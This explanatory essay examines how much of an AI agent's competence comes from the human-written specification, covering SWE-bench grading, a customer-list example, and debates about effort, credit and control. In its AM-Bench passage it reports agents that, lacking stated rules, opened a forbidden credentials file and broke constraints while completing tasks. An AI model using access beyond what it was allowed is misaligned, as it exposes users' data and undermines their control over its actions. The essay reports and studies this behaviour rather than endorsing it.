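# How much of an AI agent's competence comes from the specification it is given

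## What a specification gives an agent

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) working on a task that takes many steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again until it finishes or runs out of time. People now give agents whole jobs, such as fixing a bug in a large program or building a new one, and agents often succeed. But a person first has to tell the agent what to do, by describing the problem, writing tests that a correct answer has to pass, or pointing to an existing program and asking for the same behaviour. People disagree about how much of the success is due to that person, partly because they use words loosely, so it helps to define the terms first.

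A specification is everything an agent receives that indicates what its user wants. The specification writer is whoever produced it, including anyone who wrote tests or a program the agent has to match. The delegator is the person who hands over the task and bears the consequences of the result. The specification writer and the delegator are often the same person.

Working programmers tend to use "spec" more narrowly. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Birgitta Böckeler (2025) looked at three tools for writing a spec before an AI writes the code, and found no general definition of the term. She proposes defining it as a structured document in ordinary language that describes how software should behave and guides a coding agent. She distinguishes this from standing context files, which hold rules and background for every job in a project. That distinction is sensible for organising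 a project, but the wider meaning is better for working out who contributed what, because a rule in a standing file saves the agent from guessing just as a rule in the request or a test does.

### Three parts, three forms

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a specification into goal, context and constraints. The goal is the final state the user wants, including what the agent should deliver and what counts as finished. Context covers the inputs, systems and working knowledge the agent needs to reach that state. Constraints set which actions the agent may take, which data it may open, whose approval it needs and what it must leave intact. The paper classifies information by what it does, regardless of whether it appears in the request, a manual or a message a tool returns.

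A request is underspecified when it omits or leaves ambiguous something the result will be judged on. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the full request is for a precise count of the lines in a file, and the ambiguous version is for a suitable summary. Another version omits the goal, so the agent knows which file to use but not what to produce. The agent can then guess or ask the delegator about what the specification leaves open. Asking is called clarification.

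Huang and colleagues score agents separately on completion (whether they finish the task) and compliance (whether they keep the rules). One of their tasks is to set the access permissions on a directory. An agent that sets them correctly but opens a forbidden credentials file on the way has completed the task without complying. When the researchers withheld the rules, agents finished about as often as before but nearly always broke those rules.

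A specification can be prose, tests or a reference implementation. Prose is quick to write and can state a purpose as well as a requirement, but readers fill its gaps differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that two engineers can read the same spec and disagree about how the system should handle unusual cases, and that a set of tests resolves the disagreement. A test is a small program that runs the work on a chosen input and checks the output. It leaves no room for interpretation on that input but doesn't cover any others.

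A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour defines the correct answer. It covers every input the program can handle, including ones that no living person has thought about. It takes by far the most work of any form of specification to produce from scratch, although the delegator may be able to use one that somebody else built years ago.

Making any form of specification good enough for an agent to succeed takes human time, skill and knowledge, which together make up the specification burden.

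### The software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that turns the text into action by feeding the model its context, running the tools it calls, and returning the results. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* also includes memory of past interactions in the harness. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

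People also write harnesses, and a good one can greatly improve an agent's results. This complicates any split of the work between "the human" and "the AI". OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the same model, GPT-4, solved 2.7% of a set of coding tasks with an early harness and 28.3% of the same tasks with a later one.

### How a coding benchmark grades an agent

Those tasks came from SWE-bench, and much of the evidence about coding agents comes from benchmarks built the same way. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers keep shared collections of code called repositories. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature files a written report called an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the code that usually comes with tests, and the project's maintainers merge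 it if they are satisfied.

The researchers gathered about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after the developer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions created by the fix, since nobody could guess their names from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

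For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The graders withhold the developer's fix and the tests that came with it. These hidden tests automatically grade the agent's work.

1. The agent edits the code and hands in a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
2. The grading software sets up a clean copy of the old repository and adds the hidden tests to it.
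3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit, the software tries to repair the formatting, and if that fails too the score is zero.
4. It runs the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. These check whether the agent has dealt with the issue.
5. It runs the tests that passed both before and after the fix. These check whether the agent has broken anything else.
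6. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit.

All this happens inside containers, sealed-off software environments that, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, keep the results consistent from one machine to another.

The median task has a 140-word issue and a repository of just under 1,900 files. The developer's fix usually changed about 15 lines in a single function. One hidden test checks the fix, and 51 check that the rest of the code still works.

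One task that OpenAI singled out as good shows that a specification can work with very little prose. A user of SymPy, a library for algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and pasted the three lines of code that made it crash. The hidden test runs kernS on that expression and checks that it returns the right result, so any sound repair will pass.

The issue's 140 words are only part of the specification. The agent also has the repository, including the project's conventions, neighbouring functions and older tests, which all narrow down what a good fix looks like. The people who write the hidden tests also help specify the task, because those tests determine what counts as success, but the agent cannot see them. Using hidden tests is fair only if the agent can work out what they check from the issue and the repository, and audits have since found many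 tasks where it cannot.

The design still spread, and the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) covers successors for other programming languages, issues that include images, and longer jobs. Scores also rose quickly. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the original tasks, and by February 2026 the top score on a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

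### One request, written three ways

An example shows what happens to the decisions in a task as the specification grows. Suppose a manager at a small company wants a list of customers for a mailing and writes one line to an agent with access to the company's systems: "Export the customer list for marketing."

The agent has to settle almost everything, including who counts as a customer, which columns to include, which of two databases to read, and whether people who have declined marketing email belong on the list. It may settle some of this well, for example by copying the layout of last year's export if it finds that in a shared folder. It may also settle things without really deciding, for example by taking the first table with "customers" in its name.

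Now suppose she writes a paragraph asking for a spreadsheet of everyone who has paid an invoice in the past twelve months, with one row per person showing name, email address and country. She tells the agent to read from the reporting database and never the live one, leave out anyone who has declined marketing email, and save the file only in the marketing folder. The paragraph has a goal, some context and several constraints. It took her perhaps ten minutes to write, plus the time she once spent learning that there are two databases and that querying the live one slows down the shop.

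In the third version, a colleague adds tests that the agent can run. He makes up a database of eight customers and writes out the file that should result. One customer paid an invoice and got a full refund, so the file omits that customer. Two accounts share an email address, so the file has one row for them, with the name from the newer account. The paragraph covered neither case. The colleague thought of them because he had once cleaned up after a mailing that got them wrong.

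| Decision | One line | Paragraph | Paragraph with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a customer | agent | writer | writer |
| Columns and file format | agent | writer | writer |
| Which database to read | agent | writer | writer |
| Whether to include people who declined marketing email | agent | writer | writer |
| Whether a refunded invoice counts as paid | agent | agent | writer |
| What to do with two accounts on one email address | agent | agent | writer |
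| What to do when a customer declined by phone and only a free-text note records it | agent | agent | agent |
| How to write the database query | agent | agent | agent |

The decisions in the last two rows are left to the agent for different reasons. Nobody at the company cares how the agent writes the query, provided the file is right. The phone note matters a lot, and is left to the agent only because neither writer thought of it. A longer specification leaves fewer decisions open, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones are harmless.

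If the colleague had kept his tests hidden, the agent would have been graded on the refund rule with no way to learn it. If the company still had an old export script, the manager could have skipped the paragraph and asked for a file identical to the one the script produces. That would have settled nearly every row, though the agent might also have had to reproduce a forgotten bug that drops customers with no country on record.

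### Credit, cost and control

"Whose work is it?" can mean at least three things, and the customer list gives a different answer to each.

The question of how much competence comes from the specification can be about credit, and whether the agent or the specification's writer made the result good. One way to find out is to change one contribution while keeping the other fixed. A researcher can give the same specification to a weaker agent, or remove parts of the specification and give the rest to the same agent, with the task and grading unchanged. If success collapses in both cases, both contributions were necessary. There is then no reason to expect their shares to add up to 100%, and there may be no good answer to what percentage belongs to the writer.

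The question can also be who does the work of specifying a task. This work is easy to undercount because much of it is done by people other than the delegator and the agent. A 140-word SWE-bench task, for example, required a user to find the fault and a developer to write the tests. OpenAI later engaged 93 developers to check whether 1,699 of the tasks were fair, with three developers reviewing each task, or about 5,100 reviews in total. An agent's score doesn't reflect any of this labour. In the customer list example, the hardest information to acquire was probably the colleague's memory of a mailing that went wrong, which he gained long before the agent was involved.

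A third matter is control, meaning who determined what the result would be like. The writers have more control in each successive row of the table, but a writer need not be the delegator. The manager has to live with a rule about shared email addresses that her colleague chose and that she may never have read. People who had no agent in mind can also have control. OpenAI noted in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that the developers whose tests now grade coding agents wrote those tests to validate one specific change and did not intend them as a general standard for solving the problem.

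The effort a manager puts into a specification, the credit for the result, and her control over it can vary independently. Suppose the agent gets only the one-line request and, unprompted, leaves out everyone who declined marketing email. The manager has put in almost no effort, and the agent deserves the credit for a good decision. She got the list she would have wanted, but she had no control over that decision, and the agent may not make it next time.

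People arguing about agents often confuse these questions. If one person reports that writing requirements took most of the hours on a project, and another replies that the agent designed the program and wrote every line, both can be right, because the first is talking about effort and the second about credit. People with opposing views on specification are often answering different questions in this way, so it helps to check which question each side is answering.

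## The view that specifying is most of the work

Some programmers hold that whoever writes the specification still does most of the work, even when an agent writes all the code. This is mainly a claim about effort, and it has a strong and a moderate form. Those who hold the strong form argue that a specification precise enough to determine a program is itself a program, so writing one for an agent saves little. Those who hold the moderate form accept that agents save a great deal of labour, but argue that the scarce human work is now deciding what to ask for and checking the result.

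### Specifications that look like code

Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, set out the strong form of this view in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). She is answering people who say engineers can write specifications and leave the coding to agents, and she thinks they have two misconceptions.

The first is that a specification is simpler than the code it describes. The business case for agents depends on this, because delegating work is only worthwhile if specifying it takes less effort than doing it. The second is that writing a specification must be more thoughtful than writing code. Advocates of agents use this to reassure people who expect agents to produce code that nobody can maintain.

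Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns a coding agent to each open task on a project board. OpenAI published it as a specification file alongside a version in the programming language Elixir, and invited readers to have an agent build their own version from the file. In the file, Gonzalez found lists of database fields with their types, a section repeated on purpose to help coding agents, and blocks of code. One rule makes the program wait ten seconds before first retrying a failed task, then doubles the wait each time, up to five minutes. The file gives this rule as a formula that a programmer could paste into a program almost unchanged. She concludes that making a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program requires turning it into code or something very like it.

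She then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs. After she prompted Claude to fix them, the system still made no progress on the test task of creating an empty repository. She doubts that more detail would help, since the file is already one-sixth the size of the Elixir program. She also points out that most programs that read YAML, a common format for configuration files, don't fully follow its specification, even though that specification is extremely detailed and has a set of conformance tests.

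On the second misconception, Gonzalez agrees that specifying ought to be harder than coding, because it makes people think critically before they build. But companies that adopt specifications to go faster take away the time for that thinking. Parts of the Symphony file read to her like the output of an AI that didn't understand the whole.

Berry and Wing (1984) offer some older support for this worry. They compared writing a specification before the program with building a prototype before it, and suggested that both methods work because the final implementation is the second time someone has thought carefully about the problem. If one agent drafts the specification and another implements it, a person may not have thought the problem through even once.

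### Where the argument comes from

Gonzalez takes her explanation from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* in the late 1970s. People then hoped that machines that took instructions in English would carry more of the burden. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is also work, and a badly chosen interface can add work on both sides. He thought formal notation helped the people who used it, because its few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He also said that algebra stalled for as long as mathematicians wrote it out in words.

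Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. People have since built them. The machines he had in mind carried out a nonsensical instruction as faithfully as a sensible one, whereas an agent can notice an obvious slip and correct it or ask. His point about language still holds, though, because it is easy to write a paragraph that sounds complete but isn't.

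In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out a large, exact structure of interlocking concepts. The accidental difficulties come from expressing that structure in a programming language and running it on a real machine. If the accidental part takes a fraction *a* of all the effort, a tool that eliminates it makes the whole job 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. The job goes twice as fast if *a* is one half, and a tenfold gain needs *a* to be nine-tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, so he expected no tenfold gain from any tool for expressing programs.

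Brooks counted design and testing as essential work, along with specification. An agent that reads a short bug report, finds the fault, chooses a repair and tests it is therefore doing some of the essential work. His arithmetic would limit how much effort agents can save only if all their work were accidental.

Brooks also passed on an argument from the computer scientist David Parnas about "automatic programming", the old hope of generating programs from a problem statement. Parnas said that in most cases a person has to specify the method of solution and not just the problem. Brooks allowed exceptions such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and known methods have clear rules for choosing between them, but he found it hard to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software. Later events have contradicted both men, as agents now produce working fixes from many bug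 reports that, like the one about SymPy's kernS function, describe only a problem.

Brooks's claim that clients cannot say in advance what they want has held up better. He thought it impossible to specify a modern program completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. His remedy was to build quick prototypes and let the client react to them. By this reasoning, agents may reduce the specification burden, because they make prototypes easy to build. The team behind Symphony reports working this way in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026). They file tickets for agents to try out ideas, then throw away the attempts they don't like.

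William Swartout and Robert Balzer had reached a related conclusion in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982). They argued that specifying and building have to mix, although the advice of the time was to finish the specification first. They gave two reasons. First, the available technology can force a change to the specification. For instance, a programmer who stores a stack of items in a fixed block of memory has to specify a limit on its depth. Second, a choice made while building can suggest an improvement, as when a programmer finds that an existing search routine supports wildcards and adds them to the specification as a feature for users.

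*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a modern case in which the job was to remove a basic design assumption from a program of 717,000 lines. After a request and one exchange about scope, an agent wrote a specification covering 110 files. It then compared the specification with the code, listed the errors and rewrote the specification. It did this fourteen times, in sessions that averaged 35 minutes. By the time it found no new errors, the agent had made roughly 85 corrections, the list of affected files had grown to 160, and the specification was 55 pages long.

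Writing those 55 pages required studying the code, as Swartout and Balzer would have predicted, but the agent did both. A long specification is therefore poor evidence that a person spent a long time on it, which weakens any argument based on the length of a file like Symphony's.

### Does precision cost as much as code?

If "determine a program" means picking out exactly one program, the strong form is close to true by definition. But people who delegate a task rarely need one exact program. Hillel Wayne makes this objection in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, which answers a comic strip with the same message as Gonzalez's essay. He says a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and a piece of code is one member of that set. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres leaves open the programming language, the layout and the number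 of decimal places. If she is happy with whatever the agent makes, her request was sufficient even though it was far from complete.

Suppose a program involves twenty independent yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible programs. Specifying exactly one of them means settling all twenty decisions. If the delegator cares about only five, the specification only has to settle those five, and any of the 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs that match it would satisfy her. The agent makes the other fifteen decisions. She may not have to write down all five, because the agent may get some right from shared convention. But she needs to know which ones it would get wrong, and finding that out can take longer than writing them down.

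Even a specification that fully determines the answer can be much easier to write than a good program. Panchekha, a computer scientist who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, gives the Fibonacci numbers as an example of a function that is simple to specify. They start with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it: F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2). One can run this definition as a program, so in this case the specification is code, but it is very inefficient. It computes the same values repeatedly and needs about 41 billion function calls to reach F(50). A loop that keeps the last two values needs only 49 additions. Someone still has to think of the loop, and it need not be the person who wrote the definition.

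Gonzalez's evidence is weaker than it first looks. If effort is proportional to length, writing a file one-sixth the size of the program saves a lot of it. But effort may not depend on length, since the file could contain all the hard decisions and the program mostly routine code. In that case her argument has to be about those decisions, and the file's resemblance to code doesn't show how long they took. The YAML example is evidence against her view. If a detailed enough specification were code, writing a program that reads YAML would be clerical work. Programmers have had the specification and the tests, and most still haven't written a program that conforms, so a lot of the difficulty must come after the specifying.

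Her failed build is one attempt with one agent in one language. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built the Elixir version in one go. They then had it build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and used the results to find ambiguities in the specification and simplify it. They say Codex succeeded in every language. They have an interest in saying so and don't define success, but their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the file is too vague to build from. It does support Gonzalez on another point, because the team built two versions of Symphony before extracting the specification, so some of the decisions in the file came from building and using those versions.

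Monperrus (2026) tested this more directly in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. He had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, then gave the specification to Claude Code with a one-line request to implement it in a single Python file. The resulting program worked without manual edits. He gave that program the same specification and request, and it produced another working coding agent. He checked both programs by hand.

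Monperrus concludes that engineers should review and maintain the specification and treat the code as something they can regenerate at any time. One limitation he reports is evidence against the strong form of the view, even though his conclusion sounds like it. The experiment succeeds only with recent top models, and older or smaller ones write programs that won't run or that behave wrongly. If the 926 words had contained everything in the program, a weaker model should have been able to transcribe them into code, so the stronger model was adding something. It is less clear whether this works for much larger jobs. He cites a 34,900-word specification from the company StrongDM as encouraging evidence, but warns that long documents are harder to verify and can contradict themselves.

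So the strong form implies that someone or something has to supply every decision the delegator cares about, but not that specifying takes as much work as coding. Gonzalez ends by saying that no agent can reliably supply detail missing from an unclear document. That is true of the refund rule in the customer list, which an agent could only guess, but an agent can reliably work out how to write the database query.

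### The horse that could do arithmetic

A related criticism is about who deserves credit for a model's answer. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof. He was responding to small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that the same thing happens when people prompt a language model repeatedly. When the model guesses wrong, a person who knows the answer asks for another guess, perhaps with a hint, and stops when the answer is right. He assigns the credit and the blame for the final answer to the person. He adds that the method is of doubtful use when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it.

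Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, came to this from experiments on whether models could plan. GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Its score fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that ordinary planning software handles easily. These results are for models several generations old, so they are poor evidence about current agents. The Clever Hans charge doesn't depend on them, because a person can steer a strong model as easily as a weak one.

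Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program re-prompts the model, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or just tell the model to try again. These are good questions to ask of any demonstration. In SWE-bench, for example, nobody who knows the answer steers the agent while it works.

Tests that an agent can run itself are an intermediate case. They show when its answer is wrong, but not what the right answer is. Kambhampati favours a similar arrangement, in which the model proposes answers and a separate, reliable program checks them. Giving the human all the credit seems right when the prompts contain the answer, but seems to go too far when they contain only a way to recognise it, since for many problems recognising a solution is far easier than finding one.

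### The cheapest amount of specification

The moderate form is easier to defend. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), the bottleneck for reliable AI-written software is the gap between what users intend and what they have made explicit. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes the same idea in terms of effort. A one-line prompt lets the agent start at once, but someone then has to review the output, explain what they really meant, run the tests again and find the next gap. A full formal specification avoids much of this, but it takes a lot of work to write and needs its own review. The essay concludes that the total effort is usually lowest somewhere in between.

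One can write the argument as a sum. Let *s* be the amount of specification, W(*s*) the cost of writing and reviewing it, and R(*s*) the cost of checking and correcting what the agent produces. The total is

T(*s*) = W(*s*) + R(*s*).

W rises with *s*, and R is supposed to fall. Their total is U-shaped if the first few lines save more correction work than they take to write and later additions save less. The total is lowest where a small addition saves as much work as it takes to write, which is where W′(*s*) = −R′(*s*).

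Neither condition is guaranteed. If an agent would do a small job correctly from one line, any further specification is wasted, and the total rises from the start. If a mistake would be disastrous, it may be worth specifying well past the point where people normally stop. R may not keep falling, because, as the O'Reilly essay points out, agents can get confused by long documents full of outdated plans. Better agents also change both parts of the total. They make fewer mistakes to correct, and they can draft the specification themselves, so it is hard to say whether the total will be lowest with more specification or with less.

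According to the O'Reilly essay, the right amount of specification depends on the kind of work. Routine jobs such as converting data deserve more than exploratory work, because tests for them are easy to write. Chains of agents need the most care at each handover, because the second agent will build on whatever the first one misunderstood. This is plausible, but the essay offers no data for it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) draws a similar curve and states that both its shape and the existence of an optimal range are hypotheses.

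*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much the specification contributes. Smékal wrote twelve specifications for each of five SWE-bench tasks, ranging from a pasted error log to a document that revealed the fix. One model, Kimi K3, attempted every version fifteen times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in total. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of the user's need raised the cost of a run by 29.7%. Removing a single section usually made little difference, but the agent needed 7% more steps without the section of concrete examples.

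This looks like the left-hand side of the U, but the amounts are tiny. An average run cost between 12 and 56 cents, depending on the thinking effort, and the short description added roughly 3 to 17 cents. Someone paid $60 an hour earns 17 cents in ten seconds of writing. The shorter specifications didn't measurably lower the success rate either, though the model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so a better specification had few failures to prevent. At low thinking effort, the pasted error log was the cheapest of the realistic specifications on four of the five tasks. An error log takes seconds to supply, so the kind of information in a specification can matter more than the amount, and a curve with only "amount" on the horizontal axis doesn't show this.

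A more detailed specification can also make the agent more expensive to run. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent works out a detailed specification before another builds the program, which increased the total cost of running the models by 48% to 130%. Much of the increase came from writing the specification, but with most models the building stage also cost more, because the agents wrote larger and more complete programs. Since the extra money paid for a different product, a curve that assumes the same product at every point can't show whether it was worth spending.

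The U-shaped curve is a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it. Smékal counted tokens, dollars and steps, but didn't time anyone writing a specification or correcting an agent's work. For most people who delegate to agents, that time probably costs far more than the tokens.

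## The view that the agent supplies most of the detail

People who think the agent supplies most of the detail often point to how little they type. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software with a model while hardly looking at the code. In his post, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy describes making requests like "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half". He accepts every change unread and pastes in error messages without comment, which usually fixes the problem. Someone who gets a program this way can't have supplied most of its detail.

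### A few words can settle hundreds of choices

Someone who asks for a to-do list app doesn't mention that she wants to tick off finished items or that today's items should still be there tomorrow. She has used such apps, and the agent has learned from descriptions and code for thousands of them, so they fill most of the gaps in the same way. A well-known name can convey even more detail. In *mistralai/mistral-vibe*, Willison tested Mistral's coding agent by asking it for "a space invaders game" that would run in a web page. He didn't have to explain that the aliens come down in rows and the player shoots at them from below.

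Suppose a small program involves 100 independent choices, and the agent's default matches what the user wants 99% of the time. On average the agent gets one choice wrong, and the user can correct it with one more sentence. If the defaults match only 90% of the time, it gets ten wrong. The argument from shared convention is that ordinary software is close to the first case, so the user only has to specify the exceptions. There will usually be at least one, because even at 99% the chance that all 100 choices are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

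In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get such choices right. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, and checked whether the output met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format. It was 65.2% for requirements taken from existing prompts, so people often spell out things the model would have done anyway. These models are now old, and the strongest of the three met the most unstated requirements, so current ones probably do better.

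The obvious objection is that people often want new software because existing software doesn't do what they need. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) uses the example of a login page. A request for one will probably produce something basic that works, but a user who wants a blue button, or a particular shade of blue, has to say so. The agent can't infer her own preferences or rules peculiar to her company from convention. The models that Yang and colleagues tested were much worse at requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather, and reliably met just 22.9% of these when the prompt left them out. The rule about refunded invoices in the customer list is one such requirement.

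*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that users expect but don't state. For example, a user who asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb before a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 such scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely, so the score is weak evidence of how agents handle ordinary requests. But at least one leading model could work out the unstated requirements in each scenario.

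Conventions also change without the user's knowledge. Amplifying, a company that sells research to makers of programming tools, gave Claude Code 810 requests that named no product, such as "add caching". According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the model Claude Fable 5 chose Stripe every time it picked a payment service. For caching, which means storing results so that a program can reuse them, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own code, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of its choices. A developer who relied on the old default would often get a different design from the same request after upgrading. The study didn't measure whether users wanted what the agent chose, so it shows the defaults' consistency but not their quality.

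Yang and colleagues similarly found that when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements became at least 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

How much a user needs to say may depend on the task. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents given realistic user requests, concludes that people needn't write full issue reports. It advises them to state the behaviour they want when reporting a bug, and to explain why they want a feature when requesting one. Both are facts about the user that an agent can't always infer from the code.

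### People need instructions too

Clients write briefs for human contractors, and nobody concludes that the client did the contractor's work. If needing a specification doesn't count against a person, it is hard to see why it should count against an agent.

Vivek Haldar makes a version of this argument in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*. He agrees with Dijkstra that formal notation is valuable for algorithms and operating systems. But he thinks most applications today have no clear definition of correctness, and that their business specifications have always been imprecise prose. Like Brooks, he thinks people work out what they want while building. If they didn't, he says, product managers could hand engineers a document and never need to speak to them again.

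Marc Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, likewise describes specifications as the product of a conversation, often an informal one with some "hand-waving over lunch". He thinks language models let people include their computers in that conversation. *Spec-Driven Development*, by the software company Software Mansion, compares an agent to a new developer on a poorly documented project, who also breaks things or works too cautiously, and calls this "a knowledge problem, not an intelligence problem".

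But a good contractor helps to write the specification. An experienced person given the one-line request for a customer list might ask whether refunded invoices count. Someone who worked on last year's mailing would remember the trouble with shared email addresses. If the request made no sense, either would probably say so before starting. The client can therefore give a contractor a worse brief than she could give an agent that simply starts work.

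Agents can do some of this when people set them up for it. In *How to write a good spec for AI agents* (2026), Addy Osmani advises developers to have the agent ask about anything ambiguous before it writes code, and to save the specification in a file, partly because an agent loses the earlier conversation when it restarts. These habits narrow the gap between agents and employees, but the delegator still has to request the questions and keep the file up to date. An employee would remember the rule about refunds after hearing it once. Researchers have begun to test how well agents notice gaps in a specification by themselves.

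Contractors also need specifications, so an agent's need for one doesn't show that it lacks ability or that the specification writer deserves all the credit. The comparison is much weaker as an argument that agents save effort. Writing requirements for people is slow and expensive, and an agent that needs the same brief as a contractor doesn't reduce that work.

### Specifications that already exist

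A delegator doesn't have to write a specification if she can reuse one. Standards, test suites and old programs already describe a great deal of software, often in more detail than anyone would write for a single job.

In February 2026, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Cloudflare had tried to rebuild it before and failed. Faulkner writes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that he first spent a couple of hours planning the design with the model. He then gave it one task at a time, ran the tests, and either accepted the code or sent back the errors for another attempt. After more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model fees, the new version covered 94% of the features Next.js offers programmers.

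Faulkner credits better models, but also the existing materials. Next.js had extensive documentation and thousands of tests, many of which he could copy, and another project called Vite handled some of the hardest engineering. He thinks the work would have gone much less well if any of these had been missing. In *tldraw issue*, Willison (2026) goes further, concluding that a comprehensive test suite is now enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch. The post was about tldraw, a drawing library whose developers had apparently decided to hide their tests from imitators, though the proposal turned out to be mostly a joke. In explaining it, the developer said the product's value lay in making good new decisions for its users, which imitators couldn't get from a copy of today's tests.

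Somebody still had to write the documentation and tests. Faulkner acknowledges this, saying of the Next.js team that his version "wouldn't exist without the standard they set." He spent perhaps a few days planning and correcting, while their work took years. The argument from inherited specifications is therefore strong evidence that the next person to delegate a job has little to specify, but weak evidence that the agent needed little human specification.

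Reused specifications can also contain mistakes. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, told the research firm Forrester that the agents had reproduced security flaws from the original Next.js. The tests the agents had to pass evidently didn't catch these flaws, and nobody had told the agents to check the new version against every published Next.js flaw. According to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Knecht thinks that instruction would have helped a great deal.

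Rules can also be hard to find in old programs. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent carried over rules that the old code stated as explicit checks but missed others that depended on optional parameters or settings. One missed rule stopped users from deleting certain codes, some of which the program loaded from a database at startup. The paper recommends stating important restrictions explicitly, but the people who knew about them may have left years ago.

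### Letting the agent write the specification

If no specification exists, the delegator can ask an agent to draft one. GitHub publishes a toolkit for this, Spec Kit, and *Spec-driven development with AI*, also from GitHub, describes its four stages. The user says briefly what she wants and why, and the agent expands this into a full specification. She then names the technology and any constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent then divides the plan into small tasks and carries them out. Osmani recommends a similar method, and his example starts from one sentence asking for a to-do list app with user accounts, a database and a simple interface.

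Monperrus showed that agents can write specifications that work. GitHub says that a request like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated, and that the agent will guess some of them wrongly. An agent that drafts a specification from the same request still has to guess, but the delegator can see many of the guesses before the agent builds anything on them, when they are easy to change.

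She does have to check the draft, though. GitHub tells users that their role "isn't just to steer. It's to verify." Checking what a draft contains is usually easier than writing one. The manager in the customer list example would quickly notice a line that said to include people who had declined marketing email. She would be much less likely to notice that the draft didn't mention people who had declined by phone.

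Whether a delegator can check the agent's draft also depends on its form. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne argues that a detailed specification doesn't have to be code, but he still expects companies to need programmers to write specifications. He cites Cucumber, a tool that failed to get business people to write formal specifications. Reading is easier than writing, so a manager might follow a draft she couldn't have written. But if the agent writes its draft as a test suite, many delegators won't be able to check it.

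Nobody seems to have good figures on how long people spend checking drafted specifications, but there are some for code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. They completed more tasks, but review time, defects and incidents per pull request all rose several times faster than the number of tasks. This suggests that any estimate of the hours an agent saves on writing should also count the hours people spend on checking. However, the data don't prove that AI caused the increases, and a specification is usually shorter than the code it describes.

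### The people who wrote the training data

If the agent supplies most of the detail, the people who wrote the material it learned from have a claim to some of the credit, alongside the agent and the specification writer. Faulkner says Claude understood Next.js because its training data included years of documentation, tutorials and answers to programmers' questions.

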